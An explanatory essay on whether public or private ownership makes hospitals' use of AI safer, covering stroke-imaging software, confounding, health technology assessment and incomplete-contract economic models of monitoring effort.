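# Does public or private ownership make AI deployment in critical services safer?

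## What is being compared: owners, payers and the safe use of AI

Hospitals, water companies, insurers and benefits agencies provide services that people cannot easily go without. Governments own some of them, charities own others, and investors own the rest. Many now use artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that learns patterns from data, to read scans, sort claims or predict which patients will get worse. Policymakers and researchers disagree about whether these organisations use AI more safely under public or private ownership. Some expect a public owner to take more care because it has no investors to satisfy. Others expect private owners to adopt useful tools sooner and drop poor ones faster. A third group thinks budgets, staff skill and rules matter more than ownership.

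The dispute concerns deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their own service. Developers (or vendors) build and sell the systems, and they are usually private companies even when the deployer is a public hospital. Health care offers the most evidence, because publicly run and market-driven health systems have both spent decades evaluating and buying new technology. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence in Health* (Romano, 2026) summarises a report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries: AI was already common in health administration, but large-scale clinical use remained limited.

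Clinical use of AI has spread in stroke care, where a public and a shareholder-owned provider make a convenient comparison. Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust belongs to England's National Health Service (NHS). In March 2024 it began using RapidAI software that analyses brain scans for a blocked large vessel and maps blood flow, according to the BBC's *Hospital starts using AI to treat stroke patients*. Clinicians at the larger hospital in Birmingham, which takes the trust's transfers, can open the same scans. Good Samaritan Hospital in San Jose, California, belongs to HCA Healthcare, which reports to investors in documents such as its *2025 Annual Report to Shareholders*. On 30 March 2026, the hospital announced that it had installed Lumina 3D, a different RapidAI product that turns CT scans into three-dimensional pictures of the vessels in the brain and neck (Imaging Technology News,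 2026).

The Worcestershire trust credited its software with helping more than 30 patients to get treatment they might otherwise have missed. Good Samaritan Hospital reported that images now arrive 24 minutes sooner on average. Henry Ford Health, a non-profit system in Michigan, also uses RapidAI. One of its stroke specialists reported in the American Medical Association's *How AI is helping improve stroke outcomes at Henry Ford Health* that the median time from arrival to the start of a clot-removing procedure had fallen by about 20 minutes since 2021. All three accounts come from the organisations that bought the software. Neither Worcestershire nor Good Samaritan gave an error rate in its announcement or compared itself with a similar hospital that lacked the software, so the announcements don't show which owner adopted it more safely.

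### Owner, payer, competition, regulator

Worcestershire and San Jose differ in more than ownership. The terms "public" and "private" combine four arrangements that can vary separately: who owns the provider, who pays for care, whether providers compete for patients, and who regulates the tool.

Ownership has more than two categories. The American Hospital Association's *Fast Facts on U.S. Hospitals, 2026* (2026) counts 5,121 community hospitals in the United States. Non-profit organisations, which may not distribute a surplus to owners, run 58% of them, investor-owned companies run 24%, and state and local governments run 18%. Most private community hospitals are therefore non-profit. The federal government has another 210 hospitals outside that count, many of which belong to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and treat former members of the armed forces.

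Public money often pays for care from privately owned providers. HCA's chief executive, Samuel Hazen (2026), told a committee of the US House of Representatives that in many places the company's hospitals are among the largest providers of care under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. He had an obvious interest in stressing this to legislators, but nobody disputes that Medicaid pays for treatment in these investor-owned hospitals. In England, general taxation funds the NHS, yet most family doctors work in privately owned practices under NHS contracts.

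Competition means that patients or insurers can take their business elsewhere. Whether they can do so depends heavily on place, since a small rural town may have only one hospital, whoever owns it.

The rules for AI tools are mostly the same whoever owns the hospital. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and equipment, added the stroke product Viz to its recommendations only after it had a high enough class of CE mark, which shows that a device meets European safety rules. Those rules also cover sales to private hospitals. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) likewise reviews a medical device once, for both veterans' hospitals and the private hospital chain HCA.

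| System | Who owns the provider | Who mainly pays | Competition for patients | Who regulates AI that counts as a medical device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHS hospitals, England | The state | Taxpayers | Weak; some choice for planned care | UK device regulator |
| VA hospitals, US | Federal government | Taxpayers | Weak; some veterans may use private providers at the VA's cost | FDA |
| German hospitals | Public bodies, non-profits and private companies | Sickness funds (statutory health insurers) | Moderate, mainly for patient numbers because prices follow common rules | European Union device rules |
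| US non-profit hospitals | Charities, universities, religious bodies | Public programmes and private insurers | Strong in cities, weak in many rural areas | FDA |
| US for-profit hospitals | Investors | Public programmes and private insurers | Strong in cities, weak in many rural areas | FDA |

Worcestershire and San Jose differ in every column, so a difference in safety could come from any of them. Comparisons within one country are more useful. American non-profit and for-profit hospitals have the same payers and the same device regulator, and county hospitals can represent the public side. Germany allows a cleaner comparison because its public, non-profit and for-profit hospitals treat the same insured population. *Kostentreiber Krankenhaus* (2026), from the German hospital federation (DKG), charts hospital spending by the funds that pay them.

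### What counts as a safe rollout

People often use "safe" to mean "without accidents", which is too narrow for comparing owners. A usable definition has four parts, and a hospital could in principle put a number on each:

- harm from errors, meaning patients who suffer because the AI was wrong and staff relied on it, per thousand uses;
- harm from delay, meaning patients who would have done better if the deployer had brought in a useful tool earlier;
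- detection, meaning the share of faults that the deployer finds, and how long a fault runs before someone notices it;
- correction, meaning the time from discovery to a repair, a warning to staff or the withdrawal of the tool.

A hospital that never adopts AI has no AI errors to detect or correct, but it may still harm patients by going without it. Stroke software gives some idea of the scale. When a clot blocks a large vessel in the brain, a specialist can often pull it out through the arteries, a procedure called thrombectomy. Few hospitals can do this, so the others have to spot candidates and transfer them quickly. In 2023–24 around 4% of stroke patients in the UK had a thrombectomy, while perhaps 15% might have been eligible.

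*Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England* (Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues, 2025) covers all 107 NHS hospitals in England that admit acute stroke patients. Twenty-six of them introduced software from the company Brainomix as part of the evaluation. The study compared a period before any of the 26 had the software (January 2019 to February 2020) with one after all of them did (January 2022 to February 2023). The thrombectomy rate at those 26 hospitals doubled, from 2.3% to 4.6%. At the other 81 it rose from 1.6% to 2.6%, so the procedure was spreading anyway. If the rate at the 26 had grown in the same proportion, it would have reached about 3.7%. The actual rate was higher by roughly nine procedures per thousand stroke patients.

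That figure could be too low, because by the end of the study 56 of the 81 comparison hospitals were also using some kind of stroke AI, which would shrink the measured gap. It could also be too high, because hospitals were not assigned to the two groups at random and four of the researchers, including the corresponding author, worked for Brainomix, although an outside body and independent clinicians ran the analysis. Even half of nine is a lot of people when the treatment doubles the chance of regaining independence after a major stroke, according to NHS England's *Life-changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025). The study also shows how much delay can vary under a single type of owner, since 25 public hospitals had no stroke AI in early 2023, three years after five others in the comparison group had started using it.

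Detection and correction get less attention than they deserve, partly because they distort the error count. A hospital that looks for faults will report more of them than one that does not. AI also needs more watching than most equipment because its performance can change after installation, a problem known as drift. *Infrastructure for innovation*, by the English health think tank The King's Fund, lists the usual causes: a new scanner, a different way of preparing tissue samples, a shift in the local population, or an update to the model itself. The software keeps producing answers throughout and may show no obvious sign of a fault.

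### Evaluation, purchase and monitoring

Owners can make the use of AI more or less safe at three stages. Before the tool is used, someone has to find out whether it works, either through a national evaluation or through local evaluation, which tests it on the deployer's own patients. The deployer then buys the tool and settles by contract who supplies data, who trains staff and who looks for faults. Finally, the tool has to be monitored for as long as it is in use.

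A formal review at the first stage is called health technology assessment (HTA). The HTA Glossary's *health technology assessment*, which the main international bodies in the field agreed on, defines it as a multidisciplinary process that uses explicit methods to determine a technology's value. Assessors compare the technology with what patients would otherwise get. They look at clinical effect, safety and cost, and often at ethical and organisational consequences. They can do this before a product reaches the market, afterwards, or when a health system is considering dropping it.

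To weigh unlike benefits against one price, many assessors use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. One QALY is a year of life in perfect health, and a year in poorer health counts for less. The York Health Economics Consortium's *Quality-Adjusted Life Year (QALY)* (2016) gives the sum for someone who lives ten years at a quality of 0.8 and then five at 0.5:

(0.8 × 10) + (0.5 × 5) = 10.5 QALYs.

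Suppose a new treatment would raise that total by half a QALY, to 11, and cost £15,000 more than current care. That works out at £30,000 per QALY. NICE now uses a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY in its technology appraisals, the route most new medicines take, so this treatment would fall within it. NICE has not yet extended the new range to its other programmes, including the one that covered stroke software.

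Assessors can allow conditional use of a tool while researchers gather more evidence. NICE does this for RapidAI, Viz and Brainomix's e-Stroke, which NHS hospitals may use if a health professional reviews the results and centres keep their existing procedures for reporting scans. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) software* sets out the remaining evidence gaps and the data hospitals should collect for a later review. A hospital that follows the guidance gets the tool early, but accepts some uncertainty and takes on monitoring work.

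A neurologist told the King's Fund researchers that most of the NHS had not put AI monitoring in place, largely because buyers treat a model as a finished, off-the-shelf product. Staff also described suppliers of patient-record systems who refuse access to the data, allow it without help, or charge for it. Public ownership of a hospital does not change who owns the database, and a hospital that cannot get at its own records will struggle to check a model against them.

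### Why the owner's effect is hard to isolate

Even if a study measured all this and found that public hospitals monitored their AI more closely, ownership might have little to do with it. Public and private providers also differ in size, wealth, patients and location, and each of these can affect safety by itself. Statisticians call this problem confounding. A third factor is associated with both ownership and the outcome, and its effect is mistaken for an effect of ownership.

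Size is the clearest example. BVMed's *Zahl der Krankenhäuser nach Trägern* (2024), a medical technology trade association's summary of German federal statistics, lists 534 public hospitals with 223,709 beds, 590 non-profits with 154,780 and 750 private hospitals with 98,435. The average public hospital therefore has about 419 beds, the average non-profit 262 and the average private hospital 131. Big hospitals can afford data specialists. A director of clinical innovation at an English trust told King's Fund researchers that smaller organisations may lack the capability to monitor an AI system after installation, and expected vendors would have to do it for them.

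The invented figures below show how this can affect a comparison of 100 public and 100 private hospitals. In both groups, 80% of large hospitals and 30% of small ones test an AI model on their own patients before use, so ownership has no effect.

| Hospitals that test (invented) | Large | Small | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 64 of 80 (80%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Private | 16 of 20 (80%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

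The whole 30-point gap in the last column arises because most of the public hospitals are large, not because public hospitals are more careful. The difference in size can even hide an advantage for private hospitals. If they did slightly better in each size class, at 85% and 35%, their overall figure would be 45%, still far below that of the public hospitals. Surveys that report AI testing by type of owner can be distorted in the same way.

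Differences in wealth can also be mistaken for effects of ownership. Texas County Memorial Hospital in rural Missouri bought RapidAI with the help of a $47,450 grant, according to the trade publication Hospital Management, a sum that would be a trivial expense for HCA. Resources also vary within a single public system. One digital lead in the NHS described computers that struggle to run email and a web browser at the same time, while a neurosurgeon elsewhere in the service said that the unit lacked nothing the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, had.

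Location matters because hospital ownership varies by region. According to the German hospital federation, DKG (2024), private companies run 77.8% of hospitals in Hamburg and 15.5% in North Rhine-Westphalia, where non-profits run 61.6%. A national comparison of private and non-profit hospitals that ignores location is therefore partly a comparison of those two states. Patients differ as well, and a model trained on younger or healthier people may make more mistakes in a hospital that treats older and poorer patients, however conscientious its owner.

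Researchers deal with this by comparing hospitals of similar size, or by regression, a statistical method that estimates the owner's effect while holding other recorded factors constant. Both methods can account only for what is recorded, and datasets rarely record good management. Researchers can also adjust for too much. If an investor buys a hospital and closes half its wards, the hospital is small because of its owner, and comparing it only with other small hospitals removes part of the owner's effect. Chains raise the same difficulty, and 70% of American community hospitals now belong to a larger system of some kind. Good Samaritan may have no more beds than an independent county hospital, but its parent put $5 billion into facilities and technology in 2025. Before analysing the data, researchers must decide whether to treat chain membership as a confounder or as one of the ways private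 ownership has its effect.

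## The case for public ownership

Ownership can affect safety only through the decisions owners make, and supporters of public ownership care most about how much owners spend on checking AI tools. Testing and monitoring cost money immediately, but the errors they prevent don't appear in anyone's accounts. An investor-owned hospital that cuts some of this work can pay out the savings as profit. A public hospital has no shareholders, so supporters expect its managers to have less reason to cut it.

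The lack of investors supports public ownership less than it seems to. Non-profit hospitals have no investors either, and skipping checks also helps public managers balance their budgets. But a public manager usually can't keep the savings, and may need approval from a superior who is accountable for the patients.

Supporters add that a public health system keeps its patients for life. If software misses a tumour this year, a national health service will probably pay to treat it later at a more advanced stage, while a patient with private insurance in the US may have switched insurers by then. The state therefore has a financial reason to prevent slow-developing harm, and long patient records that help detect it. But that financial reason depends more on who pays for care than on who owns the hospital. If a private hospital misses a tumour in an NHS patient, the NHS still pays for the later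 treatment. An English NHS trust that spends less on monitoring its software may also avoid the cost of a missed tumour, because another trust may treat the patient.

Public bodies are also easier to inspect. Anyone can request documents from an NHS trust under freedom-of-information law, and the US federal equivalent covers VA hospitals. Private companies usually don't have to answer such requests. But people can only ask about a tool they know exists. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, a 2026 article on clinical AI, proposes that health organisations publish a record for each consequential system, with its vendor, purpose, accountable owner, local test results, incidents and corrective actions. Public bodies already have more duties to disclose information, but a legislature could require private hospitals to publish these records too.

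### One evaluation for every hospital

Another argument concerns the cost of finding out whether a tool works. Economists call something a public good, whether or not the state owns it, if one person's use leaves just as much for others and it is hard to exclude people who don't pay. A published evaluation fits this definition well.

Suppose a sound evaluation of an AI tool costs £300,000 and is worth £20,000 to each of 100 hospitals (invented figures). Together they would gain £2 million, but no single hospital would pay for the evaluation, and each would rather wait for another to publish one. If all 100 did the work separately, they would spend £30 million to get much the same answer. A national body can spend £300,000 once and share the result with every hospital.

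The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises the US Congress on the public insurance programme for older people, made this case for medical treatments in general. Its *Producing comparative-effectiveness information* (2007) found that insurers, drug-benefit managers and manufacturers all assessed treatments, but none systematically produced and published comparisons. Some insurers avoided using such findings for fear of lawsuits. Manufacturers spent 15.6% of sales on research and development in 2003 and 0.3% on studies after a product reached the market. The Incidental Economist's *Comparative effectiveness research as a public good*, a blog post on an article by Alan Garber, also quotes his point that doctors and patients may distrust even a well-designed study if an insurer paid for it.

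The same duplication has appeared with AI. Cancer clinicians and other staff interviewed for *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* complained about the cost of validating the same tool repeatedly in different institutions and regions. *International qualitative case studies of system-level approaches*, which covers AI in several health systems, suggests that shared evaluation services could reduce this duplication, help with purchasing and give early warning when a tool's performance drops.

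But public ownership does not guarantee a shared evaluator. Interviewees in the cancer study thought centralised Denmark was better placed to adopt AI than decentralised Sweden, although both countries have mainly public health systems. One hoped Swedish regions would start evaluating tools together and include private providers. A shared evaluator does not require public hospitals either. MedPAC's commissioners voted 15 to 0 for an independent body that would serve public and private payers and have no say over coverage. Private hospitals can read NICE's published guidance as easily as NHS trusts can.

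Some economists also doubt that free-riding is the main obstacle. *Incentivizing comparative effectiveness research* argues that the design of both public and private insurance weakens demand for such research. If insurers pay for a treatment whether or not it beats the alternative, few people have a reason to find out whether it does. On that view, better payment rules would do more than a public evaluator.

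A national evaluation can't replace local testing, so each hospital must still decide how much to test. The most precise argument for public ownership is about this kind of decision.

### Who may cut what the contract leaves out

In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), Hart, Shleifer and Vishny ask when a government should provide a service itself and when it should pay a contractor. Their main case is prisons, but they also discuss hospitals. They start from the fact that a contract can't cover everything. Whoever owns the facility decides whatever the contract leaves open, a power economists call residual control rights. In their account, this power is the only difference between public and private ownership.

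A government and a manager agree on a basic service and a price. The manager then chooses how much effort to put into two activities:

- cost-cutting effort, *e*, which saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e);
- quality effort, *i*, which adds B(i) to the value of the service, after deducting any extra running cost.

Each unit of effort costs the manager one unit of money. The first savings and improvements come easily and later ones get harder. Both sides can see what the manager has done, but neither could prove it in court, so the original contract can't reward or forbid it. The total gain to everyone is

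c(e) − b(e) + B(i) − e − i.

The best outcome, which economists call the first-best, comes from raising each kind of effort until one more unit adds as much as it costs. This happens when c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and B′(i) = 1, where c′, b′ and B′ are the effects of one more unit of effort.

A private contractor owns the facility and can cut costs without asking anyone. The contractor keeps all the savings, c(e), while the public bears the harm, b(e). The government will not pay for a quality improvement until the two sides have agreed a new price. Assuming they split the gain equally, the contractor chooses its effort on cost cutting, e, and on quality, i, to maximise c(e) + ½B(i) − e − i, which gives c′(e) = 1 and ½B′(i) = 1. The contractor cuts costs too much because the first condition leaves out the harm, and puts too little effort into quality because half the value of that effort goes to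 the government.

A public employee needs the government's approval for either kind of change. The government counts the harm when it bargains, so the two sides divide the net gain, c(e) − b(e) + B(i). The employee's position is weaker because the government could appoint someone else to carry out part of the idea. The parameter λ (lambda) is the fraction of the gain that would be lost without this particular employee. It is 1 if the employee is irreplaceable and 0 if any successor could use the employee's ideas in full. The employee gets half of that fraction of the gain, and so chooses e and i to maximise (λ/2)[c(e) − b(e) + B(i)] − e − i. The first-order conditions are (λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 and (λ/2)B′(i) = 1.

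Public employees therefore cut costs and improve quality less than they should, and they improve quality less than a contractor would unless λ is 1. The case for public ownership in this model rests on their weaker cost-cutting, which is good when the available cuts are harmful but bad when they are harmless.

### A worked example with AI checks

Let *e* be the effort a hospital puts into finding checks on an AI tool that it can do without. It might skip the test on local patients, review fewer cases each month or give radiologists less time per scan. Let *i* be effort spent making the tool safer, such as adjusting its alert threshold to the local population. Suppose

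c(e) = 20√e, b(e) = k·e, B(i) = 20√i,

where k is the harm to patients from each unit of cost-cutting effort. It would be high for software that acts with little human review and low for software whose mistakes staff catch anyway.

One more unit of e adds 10/√e to savings and k to harm, and one more unit of i adds 10/√i to quality. The private owner chooses e = 100 (from 10/√e = 1) and i = 25 (from 5/√i = 1). An irreplaceable public employee (λ = 1) chooses e = 100/(2 + k)² (from ½(10/√e − k) = 1) and also i = 25. The first-best levels are e = 100/(1 + k)² and i = 100.

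| | Cost-cutting effort *e* | Quality effort *i* | Cost saved | Change in unwritten quality | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful cuts (k = 0.8)** | | | | | |
| First-best | 31 | 100 | 111 | +175 | 156 |
| Private | 100 | 25 | 200 | +20 | 95 |
| Public | 13 | 25 | 71 | +90 | 123 |
| **Mostly harmless cuts (k = 0.1)** | | | | | |
| First-best | 83 | 100 | 182 | +192 | 191 |
| Private | 100 | 25 | 200 | +90 | 165 |
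| Public | 23 | 25 | 95 | +98 | 145 |

The total gain is higher under public ownership when cuts are harmful and under private ownership when they are not. The gains are equal when k is about 0.41.

The column for unwritten quality is closer to what most people mean by safety, and the public hospital scores higher there in both cases. When the cuts are mostly harmless, it is slightly safer (98 against 90), but the private hospital saves twice as much money. Whether private ownership is better in that case depends on how much weight a small loss of safety should carry. The model gives equal weight to a pound saved and a pound's worth of harm.

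These results depend on the employee having some bargaining power. If λ is 0.5, the public employee's quality effort drops from 25 to about 6. With k at 0.1, unwritten quality is then about 49 in the public hospital and still 90 in the private one, so the private hospital is both safer and cheaper. With k at 0.8, the public hospital remains safer (about 47 against 20), but its total gain falls to 78, below the private hospital's 95. The two gains are equal at this k when λ is about 0.66. A data scientist who builds a monitoring system that the trust can run just as well without them has a low λ and so, in this model, little reason to build it.

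The paper assumes that cost cuts never do more damage than they save, although it notes that such cuts are possible. This assumption probably makes the case for public ownership look weaker than it should for AI. It holds in the paper's example, because at k = 0.8 it is true for any *e* up to 156 and nobody chooses more than 100. But a hospital using AI could easily violate it. Skipping the review of a sample of stroke alerts might save a few hours of work a month, and a fault missed as a result could leave several people disabled.

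"The Proper Scope of Government" also assumes at first that the government acts purely in the public interest. When the paper relaxes this assumption, corruption leads to too much privatisation, because a politician can get a bigger bribe for selling a facility than for appointing someone to run it. Patronage, meaning the use of public jobs to win votes, leads to too little privatisation.

Hart and colleagues thought that both the gains from innovation and the damage from cost-cutting were very large in health care, so their model doesn't settle whether hospitals should be public or private. But they noted that patients often can't tell when a hospital has left out care to save money. Competition therefore disciplines hospitals less than it does schools, which strengthens the case for some government ownership. Patients are even less likely to know whether anyone has checked the software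 that read their scan.

### Can a contract require good monitoring?

This argument depends on the claim that the quality of monitoring can't be written into a contract. In *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership*, Hart (2003) makes the general point that if a government could write a complete contract, it could get any behaviour it wanted from a private firm and would have no need to own it. When contracts are incomplete, a private owner may engage in "quality shading", cutting cost and quality while staying within the letter of the agreement. The terms of the contract determine how much room the owner has to do this.

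*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, and that monitoring is rarely funded and even more rarely mandatory. But contracts that omit monitoring are not evidence that contracts can't require it, since buyers may not have asked for it.

*Outsourcing Public Services* (Andersson, Jordahl and Josephson, 2019) ranks aspects of service quality by how hard they are to enforce in a contract. The easiest can be written down and enforced at low cost. Next come those that can be measured only imperfectly, then those that both parties can see but cannot prove in court. The hardest are those that only the provider knows. The paper's review of the evidence favours public provision where contracting is difficult. AI monitoring has parts at every level of this scale.

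A contract can require most of the tasks that *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* lists for health systems, including validation at each site, drift reviews, recalibration and periodic performance reviews. An auditor can confirm that a review took place and how many cases it covered, but it is much harder to prove that the reviewers chose difficult cases or followed up an odd result. Prison contracts have had the same weakness. According to Hart and colleagues, the American Correctional Association's 463 standards for adult prisons mostly required a written policy on each subject and seldom specified its contents.

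A contract clause also needs someone to enforce it. In 1995, guards at a privately run immigration detention centre in New Jersey fled a riot and called the police from a pay phone. The contractor had already broken its training obligations, and the government agency had not done all it could to enforce the contract, even though its officials worked on the premises.

A payer could require a hospital to report its AI tool's error rate and impose a penalty if the rate rose. For many uses, though, the correct answer is known only months or years later, perhaps at another hospital, and the numbers are often small. Suppose a hospital's software reads scans that include 20 cancers a year and normally finds 90% of them, missing two on average, and the contract imposes a penalty for four or more misses. Even if the software were working normally, the hospital would pay the penalty by chance in about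 13% of years. If the software deteriorated and found only 80%, the hospital would pay in about 59% of years, and the payer would not detect the decline in the other 41%. Pooling results from many hospitals reduces this noise but gives less information about any one of them.

If a contract is revised each year, the payer can add a requirement after a fault comes to light. Hart and colleagues observed in the 1996 working-paper version of their article that contracts can be fairly complete for routine services with few surprises. Annual revision lets the payer respond to surprises sooner, but the two sides must agree on a price for each change, and the contractor usually knows more about its costs than the payer does.

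Schmitz (2025) modelled this problem in *Public-Private Partnerships, Asymmetric Information, and Incomplete Contracts*. Suppose a new monitoring requirement is worth £100,000 to the government and would cost the contractor between nothing and £100,000, with every amount equally likely. Only the contractor knows the actual cost. The government's best offer is £50,000, which the contractor refuses half the time, although the change would have been worth making in every case. The average loss is £12,500 per revision, so the government gains from working closely enough with the contractor to learn its costs only if doing so costs less than that.

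Contracts can therefore require monitoring more easily than they can require that it be done well. Better clauses reduce the scope for harmful cuts. This lowers k in the example, perhaps enough to give private ownership the larger total gain. Such clauses are least effective for faults that only a diligent person inside the hospital would find.

A public hospital can have the same problem if it contracts out the checks. When a small NHS trust leaves monitoring to its vendor, the vendor has the same incentives as the contractor in the economic model, even though the state owns the building. Hart's 2003 paper compares a government that hires one firm to build a facility and another to run it with a government that hires one firm for both jobs. The single firm has more reason to make the facility cheap to run, both by designing it well and by cutting quality. By analogy, a vendor that sells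 an AI model and also monitors it has a reason to build one that needs little monitoring, but also a reason to do little monitoring. Hart thought combining the jobs works best when the buyer can measure the quality of the service, and guessed that hospitals might qualify because reasonable measures of patient care exist.

### Paying private owners for safety

A government might avoid the dilemma by paying private hospitals more for better results. Hart and colleagues left this out because they assumed that nobody could verify quality. Andersson and colleagues call the model's poor fit with incentive contracts a significant drawback. Later models include such contracts and give mixed support for public ownership.

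Schmitz's *The Proper Scope of Government Reconsidered* shows that when incentive contracts are possible, ownership doesn't matter if both sides have the same information, but does if one side knows more. The second case is more realistic for AI, since a hospital knows far better than its payer how carefully its staff review the software. Dalen and Moen's *The Proper Scope of Governments When Costs Are Contractible* examines contracts that reimburse part of a private firm's costs. Sharing costs weakens the firm's reason to cut quality, but it also lets managers spend the payer's money on perks. Dalen and Moen found that public ownership was still preferable where cutting quality was an important problem.

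Lindqvist (2008), in *Will Privatization Reduce Costs?*, let the payer reward measured quality directly. In that model, a private owner keeps every pound saved, so it puts all its effort into cutting costs unless the reward for quality exceeds what the last bit of cost-cutting earns. A small bonus for monitoring AI would therefore have no effect. The highest attainable quality is greater under public ownership if payers can offer only weak rewards, and under private ownership if they can offer strong ones. When the measure is noisy, like the count of missed cancers above, a private owner risks losing money through bad luck and charges for that risk. High quality from a private provider can then cost more than the same quality from a public one, whereas in the 1997 model private provision always costs less.

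Public ownership also has a weakness in Lindqvist's model. Employees on a fixed salary tend to avoid boring or unpleasant tasks, while a private owner will do them if the payer rewards them enough. Checking a few hundred old scans every month for signs of drift is one such task, and in most months it has no visible result. Lindqvist assumed that the payer can observe such work perfectly, and in practice it can at least count the scans. A private hospital with a well-written contract might therefore do more of this part of monitoring than a public hospital that relies on its staff to volunteer.

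## The case for private ownership

Economists who favour private ownership accept that contracts do not cover everything, but argue that other pressures usually restrain private owners and that public owners have faults of their own. Shleifer made this case in *State versus Private Ownership* (1998), a year after he published the prison model with Hart and Vishny. Like Hart, he thought ownership makes no difference where a contract or regulation can cover everything. For example, a government that wants letters to reach remote villages can require private carriers to deliver there, just as it instructs its own postal service.

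Shleifer thought private owners usually do better when a contract cannot specify everything that matters, because they have stronger reasons to improve the service, while competition, reputation and non-profit status limit harmful cost-cutting. Politicians can also use state providers to win or reward political support. He wrote that for three decades after the Second World War, British governments spent a fortune keeping coal mines open because the miners' union could bring a government down. In a public hospital system, a minister might block a useful AI tool because it threatens the jobs of a well-organised group of staff, or keep a poor one after announcing it as a success.

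Shleifer conceded that politicians can take donations or bribes from private providers, then overpay them and overlook bad service. He expected privatisation to reduce corruption in most countries, but he opposed it for Russian prisons, where neither contracts nor courts would protect the prisoners. His case therefore assumes a government that can write and enforce a decent contract, which for AI requires officials who know what good monitoring looks like.

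### When state ownership would still be better

Shleifer thought the state was likely to be the better provider only in a narrow set of circumstances:

- providers have significant opportunities to cut costs in ways that damage quality the contract doesn't cover;
- innovation is relatively unimportant;
- competition is weak and consumers can't choose effectively;
- providers have little reputation to protect.

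His example is Air Force One, the US president's plane. Nobody wants its operator to save money on crew or fly a riskier route to save fuel. The service needs little innovation, and the president can't switch to a rival when the plane isn't ready.

Even where all four conditions hold, Shleifer thought a non-profit provider could be better than the state. Its managers can spend a surplus on perks or on better care, but they can't take it as profit, so they gain less from harmful cuts. Most private community hospitals in the United States are non-profit, and his argument supports them more strongly than it supports investor-owned chains.

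AI in a hospital clearly meets the condition about harmful cuts, since a contract can't easily require good monitoring. It is harder to judge whether it meets the conditions about innovation, choice and reputation.

### Improving tools and paying for the people

As in the prison model, a private owner keeps more of the gain from an improvement than a public employee would. If a private hospital's data team adjusts an alert so that nurses get fewer false alarms, the hospital keeps the money it saves on nursing time, which gives it a reason to pay for the next adjustment. In a public hospital, the team may need approval from above, and the savings may go into a general budget.

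Fierce Healthcare's *How AI is already playing a role* (2025) reports that Michael Marks, finance chief of the investor-owned hospital chain HCA, told an investor conference that HCA wanted "either a clinical or a financial return" on AI. HCA was working with Google on a tool that summarises records for nurses at the end of a shift, and was running it in eight of its 191 hospitals. Its nurses hand over patients about 400,000 times a week, so even a small improvement would pay. Marks also said that clinical tools were taking longer because of the risks to patients, and that administrative uses had the "shortest pathway to value". HCA was right to go slowly with clinical tools, but an owner who keeps the gains will look first for gains that appear in its accounts, and better detection of drift rarely produces those.

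Survey evidence on innovation is mixed. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed the 2025 answers of 2,203 non-federal hospitals, adjusting for size, chain membership, finances and other differences. Among hospitals using generative AI, which writes text such as clinical notes, for-profits were 34 percentage points more likely than government hospitals to have developed some of it themselves. Much of this work probably consists of adapting commercial models, for example by rewriting their instructions. But among hospitals that used AI, for-profits reported about four fewer of the 16 listed uses than government hospitals did.

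Innovation matters in AI, which by Shleifer's test counts against public ownership. But most of it happens at the developers, which are already private. Shleifer quotes the economist Alfred Marshall, who wrote in 1907 that a government could print a good edition of Shakespeare but could not get the works written. A public hospital that buys its AI is like the printer, because it has to choose well, adapt the product and check it, but doesn't have to invent it. Some public hospitals also build their own AI. Researchers at the University of California San Diego, a state university, built a sepsis warning system and put it into two of the university's emergency departments.

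One argument for private ownership is access to capital. *Private equity ownership and artificial intelligence adoption by hospitals* (Friebel, Arnold and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that an AI project often needs $2.5 million to $5 million up front and takes 18 to 24 months to pay for itself. A public hospital may have to find that money in an annual budget that also has to fund work on waiting lists. A private company can borrow it or raise it from shareholders, then use it to hire data scientists to test and maintain the tools.

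Friebel and colleagues compared hospitals that answered AI questions in a 2024 national survey. After adjustment for size, location and similar factors, 33% of hospitals owned by private equity had fully integrated at least one AI application, compared with 32% of non-profit and government hospitals together and 9% of other for-profits. If investors' capital were the main reason for adoption, the other for-profits should not be so far behind. But the comparison is shaky because only 70 private-equity hospitals and 105 other for-profits responded, and many belonged to the same few chains. Once the researchers accounted for chain membership, they could no longer rule out that there was no difference between these two groups.

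Richwine and colleagues found much higher use, 81% of hospitals, because they counted any current use and asked a year later. Hospitals in the top fifth for operating margin were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to use AI, so money helps. For-profit hospitals were no more likely to use it than government hospitals, while non-profits were 5 to 8 points more likely, depending on the type of AI. Neither study counted data staff, so it remains an assumption that more capital leads to better checking. Investors also expect a return on their capital, and studies of hospital performance after private-equity takeovers have had mixed results.

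### Leaving a bad hospital

A hospital whose income depends on how many patients it treats loses money when patients leave, their doctors refer them to a rival, or an insurer drops the hospital from its network. Shleifer argued that this weakens the owner's incentive to make harmful cost cuts but not harmless ones.

Much of the best evidence comes from England, where most hospitals are public. From 2006, NHS patients could choose where to have planned treatment. The government fixed the prices, so hospitals could attract patients only by offering a better service. In *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (2011), Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues studied the death rate within 30 days of a heart attack, which averaged 13.8%. The rate fell about 0.31 percentage points a year faster in places where competition was one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) stronger. Heart-attack patients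 don't shop around for a hospital, but Cooper and colleagues had expected competition for planned patients to improve management throughout the hospital, and the result fits that. Gaynor, Propper and Seiler, in *Hospital competition and patient choice can improve healthcare quality*, found that the same reform changed where patients went and saved lives in heart bypass surgery.

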